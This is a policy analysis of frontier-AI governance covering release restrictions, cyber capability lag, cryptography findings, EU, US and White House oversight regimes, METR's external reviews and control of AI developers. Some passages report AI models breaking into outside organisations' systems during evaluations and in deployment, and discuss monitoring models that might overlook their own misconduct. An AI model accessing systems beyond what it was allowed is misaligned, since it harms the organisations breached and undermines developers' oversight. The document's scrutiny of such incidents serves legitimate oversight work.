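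The government may also have stopped some models entirely. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or say what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot judge these decisions.

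### What a delay buys

As a rough guide, a restriction can help defenders for as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But defenders need part of that time to repair each flaw after they find it, so:

time available to find flaws = lag of open models − time to write a fix − time to install it

If defenders find a flaw after this period ends, it will still be open when attackers get a similar model.

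How far open-weight models lag depends on which ability researchers measure. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months in May. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

A measure of cyber capability is more relevant to software flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

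According to Anthropic's update, a serious flaw that Mythos finds takes an average of two weeks to patch. The disclosure convention allows about another 45 days for people to install the patch, for a total of about two months. Hospitals and other slow organisations might need four months.

| Lag of open models | Time to find flaws if repairs take two months | Time to find flaws if repairs take four months |
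|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |

So even with the longer cyber lag, a restriction that starts the day a developer finishes a model gives most defenders less than five months of useful searching. If the developer keeps the restriction for a year, the later months add very little protection.

This calculation assumes that people can repair every flaw at once, which the open-source maintainers clearly could not do. If they wrote all 75 patches in the 45 days after Glasswing began, repairing 3,900 flaws at that rate would take them more than six years. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because Anthropic expected many more patches soon. But even at ten times that rate, they would need nearly eight months, longer than the cyber lag.

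Paying for repairs may achieve more than extending a restriction. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in addition to the $100 million in credits. The credits can also pay for patches, since Mythos can write them, but somebody still has to check each patch before millions of computers run it.

Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because an attacker can read it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this does not need a model that can find flaws. Software makers can reduce the risk by shipping the update when they publish the fix.

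Open models also acquire dangerous abilities gradually, so attackers get some of them before an open model fully catches up. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But in a separate test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never got full control of the target, while leading American models did so on 20.

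These estimates compare restricting a model with releasing its weights immediately. Developers more often choose between a partner programme and a public launch with safeguards. If the safeguards would stop most attackers, limiting the model to partners gains much less. It also gains less if a competitor releases a similar closed model with weak safeguards before an open one appears.

### Cryptography: restricting a finding

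Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. A weakness in a cryptographic method can take years to repair, because every program and device that uses the method has to switch to a new one.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

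The NSA wanted to restrict the research as well. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused such work at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial models can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether any of these measures would become a formal requirement.

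It is unclear how complete the pause was. VandeHei wrote that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that it was unclear whether they had all stopped. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took the joint statement, which does not mention a pause, as a sign that tests were continuing. Both accounts could be right if the labs have stopped looking for new attacks but still check what each model can do before releasing it.

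Anthropic and OpenAI replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. The best argument for the NSA's position is that China cannot steal research that nobody has done. That argument supports a short pause while the labs improve their security, but a long one would leave American defenders knowing less about which methods are weak.

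Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Most organisations will probably take longer. If the labs made their discoveries in October 2026 and an open model could repeat them six months later, as estimated for software flaws, it would do so in April 2027, before even these two companies were due to finish. The October date is only an assumption, and the lag in mathematical discovery may be very different from the lag on hacking tests. But a delay would have to last much longer than six months to cover the whole move to the new standards.

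With so little time, it makes sense to tell everyone which systems to replace but keep the method of attack secret, as the labs did. But the secrecy makes it harder for people to judge how urgent the work is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, complained about having to rely on "whisper networks" to judge whether Ethereum's cryptography was still safe. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish a rating of how urgently the systems need replacing. The NSA should not be the only judge, because it also breaks codes.

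Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this research, because the world was still choosing its new standards. A weakness in a proposed method does little harm if it is found before anyone adopts the method.

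### What restrictions cost

Early access gives partners an advantage over their competitors. All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners were based in the United States, and most were already among the largest companies in their fields. Their repairs also benefit others, because billions of people use their software. A repair at Microsoft or Apple can protect a clinic in Kenya, but it does nothing for a program that the clinic's own contractor wrote.

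Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners in June. A programme for verified users could reach many more, and ordinary public models can do some of the work. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

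Foreign companies also risk suddenly losing access, as the law firm HSF Kramer warned after the June order. Including them in partner programmes, as Anthropic did that month, helps less if the US government can remove them without notice.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, arguing that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

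The opposing argument in that article is that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both sides have a point, and giving security teams verified access before they need it would resolve much of the conflict. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already removes some safeguards for professionals doing legitimate security work. Such a programme should also cover emergency response at ordinary companies, since few of them employ full-time researchers.

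Limited access also leaves fewer outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model or find problems that its own staff missed. The developer can reply that most of this work does not require the weights, and that it can give researchers hosted access under a confidentiality agreement. That works if the agreement lets researchers publish unfavourable results after a fixed period and the developer cannot refuse to renew their access because they criticised it.

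A developer may still benefit from a model that the public cannot use, for example by using it to write code or help train the next model. Some internal use is unavoidable, because staff have to find out what a model can do before they can build safeguards for it. A few hundred known employees are also easier to monitor than millions of customers. But if officials reject a release without limiting internal use, the developer may get further ahead of competitors that have nothing similar, even though it loses sales.

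Whoever chooses the partners can use that power to do favours, and TechSpot reported that the administration's criteria for GPT-5.6 were unclear. Someone has to choose, though, and officials may know about threats to a company that the developer doesn't. As with the NSA's cyber test, they could publish the general criteria while keeping those threats secret. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack would affect is a useful start, but it favours large companies. The programme could therefore reserve some places for smaller ones and fill them by lottery among qualified applicants. Limiting partners to defensive work on their own software would also make a place less valuable as a favour.

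### Open weights since 2024

In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor particular risks, set thresholds in advance and act if models crossed them. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", meaning how long open models take to match a new ability in closed ones.

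The evidence of danger is now much stronger. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. NTIA had asked for evidence of marginal risk, the extra danger that open weights add to what people can already do. The tests provide only part of that evidence because they do not measure real attacks, but they come much closer than anything available in 2024.

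The government's options have also narrowed, because the strongest open models now mostly come from China. On 3 December, Raschka's comparison put Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Blocking Ergo's release would have denied attackers very little general ability, since they could already download a model about 84 days ahead of it. The Next Web reported that, as of August, the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open models.

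In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and suggested that it might ban American companies from using their models. @IT reports that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, soon signed a letter against restricting open models. Many of them sell or depend on such models, so their opposition is unsurprising. But a ban would be a poor defence against misuse, because criminals would ignore it and a company in Hugging Face's position would lose the model it used to defend itself.

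It would be more practical to control access to the computing power that the best open models need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the Kimi K3 file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Most people who download it cannot run it at home. A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent that much computing power, which would affect far fewer people than a ban. The check would not cover smaller open models, but they are also less capable. A criminal could still use a cloud company in a country without the rule, so it would work much better if several governments adopted it.

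Restricting an open release still makes sense when a model is well ahead of every open model in a dangerous ability. A designation could require the developer to keep the weights private until outside testers have examined the model with its safeguards removed. The restriction should end once a comparable open model is available from any country.

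## Governance duties for designated developers

Most designated models will stay on the market, so for most developers a designation mainly means new duties, such as testing for risks, securing the model weights and letting outsiders check their work. The EU has made these duties law. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would do the same, and six companies have voluntarily promised President Trump similar measures.

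### Article 55 and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. The article does not specify how much testing or protection is enough.

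A voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't has to convince the European Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the measures in that chapter. The developer writes a framework that sets out risk tiers and which ones the developer will accept, and confirms it at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. It gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer then works out scenarios for each risk, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added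 safeguards and repeated the assessment.

The weak point is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A company that tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a major attack could follow every step and still release a model that a stricter company would hold back. The Commission can disagree, but it would have to dispute the estimates of a company that knows the model much better.

As a partial check, the code requires the developer to give several outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). But a developer can go without them if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. That exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

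The code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, and ten days to report a death. The duty to guard the weights does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download, much as in the 2025 export rule.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% would be about $10 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30% of turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

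### Duties by tier in the FRONTIER Act

The bill by the US House of Representatives adds duties as a developer gets bigger. According to Rep. Trahan's office:

- every frontier developer publishes a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model, and reports critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security;
- a large developer also registers, publishes a safety framework and follows it, reports catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally, and undergoes a yearly audit;
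- a very large developer also retains an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, which can see unredacted records at any time.

The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, and the verifier judges whether those promises are good enough. An audit alone would reward a company for promising little. There is already some sign of this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the second document as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but any company will promise less in a document that prosecutors can enforce. To prevent this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum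 requirements for every framework.

Verifiers would assess whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Oddly, a developer could meet this standard while refusing a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the model would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Under a better standard, verifiers would also assess whether a further safeguard is worth its cost. Their judgment would then depend less on forecasts of the model's benefits, which the developer has an incentive to inflate.

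The developer would also choose its verifier and presumably pay it, which creates a conflict of interest. The best evidence on such conflicts comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which auditors were randomly assigned to some factories, received their fee from a central fund, and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The Under Secretary could also assign verifiers at random, even if only three or four qualify.

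Under the bill, a developer could face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation. At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, or about 0.1% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum penalty is far higher for the largest companies. State attorneys general could also enforce the bill, so a developer with allies in the White House could still be penalized. An unfavorable opinion from a verifier seems to have no automatic effect unless the risk is imminent, in which case the verifier must refer the model for a possible emergency order.

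The definition of a critical safety incident also has a gap. It covers theft of weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes deception during a designed evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic might have had to report these cases as a loss of control, but its lawyers could have argued that Claude was doing what the test required. A clear duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would cover such cases.

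### The White House Accord

Break-ins like these led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
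2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and hears from the internal team and the auditor directly.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness in how companies handle internal safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to keep warnings from a committee that hears from the safety team directly.

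On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet. So the auditors will start a month before they have standards to audit against. If they help write the standards in the meantime, they will later be judging their own work.

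Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could reduce this problem. The Accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both develop AI models.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and nothing made public by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The December meeting shows that officials are at least following up. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman helps lead the task force, and his agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so advertising an audit that never took place would be risky.

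Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter of the administration's task force proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's report to the president is due within 120 days, probably in early 2027. Rep. Trahan objected that the task force lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

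| Duty | EU Article 55 and code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release, against levels the developer sets | In a published framework, for large developers | Monitoring during training and use |
| Weight security | Required | Part of the framework | No separate duty |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | To the Under Secretary | None to the government |
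| Outside check | Evaluators under the code; the Commission can also test models | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for very large developers | Auditor or evaluator that the company picks |
| Failure | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No legal penalty |

### Does outside review work?

All three schemes rely on outsiders who can judge a developer's safety work. The evaluation group METR has the most experience doing this, and its reviews of Anthropic show how much such judgments depend on access.

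*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's three reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

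Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. A conclusion that depends mainly on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

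METR had much better access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

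METR had partly anticipated this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the previous risk report, which objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automated the research. A careful reader could find this gap from the documents alone, but showing that it mattered required internal data.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is fair, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the details from a second evaluator or a government agency, which could check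 METR's reading without publishing anything.

Preparing for a review can also uncover incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. It found a fourth only while collecting files for METR, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 600 years of working days to read every transcript in that search. Evaluators therefore have to search with AI. Anthropic used Claude to look through the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. An outside team should probably use another company's model for part of this work, in case Claude tends to overlook its own misconduct.

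In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's published criticism suggests that the ties have not silenced it. It also takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models.

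The complaint that developers can revoke evaluators' access is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR access like an employee's, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. These terms are much better than those METR had for its October review, but Anthropic can still withdraw them. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to keep a verifier at all times, though the developer could presumably replace a strict verifier with a lenient one. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, and a similar rule for verifiers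 would discourage such replacements.

### Who controls the developer

Outside reviewers can only advise, and someone inside the company has to act on it. Fortune reported the governance terms that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that vote even if they give away their other shares, as they have largely pledged to do, and lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

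The argument for this structure is that public shareholders can't force the company to release a model early, and a hostile buyer can't gain control by buying shares. For a designated model, that would partly serve the purpose of a transfer restriction. But the structure could also give three people a majority of the votes at one of the world's most powerful companies. The trust limits them through the board, but Anthropic can amend the trust's powers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's safety policy also gives the board and the trust a chance to veto big advances in capability, and that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

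OpenAI's experience suggests that formal control gives a board less power than it seems to. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to fire him, but they had not explained their decision well enough for the staff to accept it.

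A designation could require a developer to get its regulator's consent before it weakens a safety trust or transfers a controlling stake to a new owner. This would preserve an arrangement the company chose itself, without requiring officials to design a better one.

### A veto, a stake or a takeover

Some proposals would give the government a share in control. The mildest is a veto share, often called a golden share, which gives the government little or no financial stake but lets it block certain decisions. The United States got one in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, and can use it to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale of the company, an exclusive licence or the release of model weights. It works quickly and leaves daily management to the company.

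The government's share would also give officials permanent leverage over the developer. A president who can block a developer's merger can ask for other things in return, such as a friendlier chatbot or the removal of an executive, without ever putting the request in writing. A law could reduce the danger by listing the decisions the share covers, requiring published reasons for each veto, and giving the vote to an independent body.

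A public stake would mainly serve to give the public part of the gains if AI makes a few companies enormously rich. Amodei's allies can point to a recent gift, mentioned by thezvi, of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. According to Basu, the company has laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 5% would be worth $100 billion. If the US government owned 10% at that value and paid out 4% of its stake each year, every American would get about $24 a year, so the stake would have to grow enormously before it replaced anyone's wages.

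The objection to a large government stake is that the government would have a conflict of interest as the company's regulator and could use its votes to influence what the company does. Norway's oil fund suggests a partial solution. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but may hold no more than 10% of the votes in any one company. A government that held small, non-voting stakes in every large developer through a fund would have less reason to favour one of them, though it would still profit from lax rules for all of them.

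Nationalisation is the most drastic proposal. Its supporters argue that a technology with decisive military value should not belong to a few founders and investors, that a state can better protect model weights from foreign spies, and that a public project would not need to rush products to market. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence.

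A government takeover of the developers would be hard. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him the power. The government would also have to compensate the owners. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Buying it at that price and Anthropic at $2 trillion would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year.

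The stronger objection to a single state project is that it would concentrate power. Today a president who wanted to misuse a leading model would need the cooperation of a company with its own lawyers and directors, and would face competitors with models nearly as good. A single state project would remove both obstacles. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that merging Western developers into one project would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. Elections and courts would still constrain the government, but it could classify the project and hide it from voters and most judges.

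Employees might be the last check. Engineers can refuse to work for a government they distrust, and OpenAI's staff showed how much a threat to leave can achieve. But a state project could impose security rules that make it hard for staff to leave or speak out.
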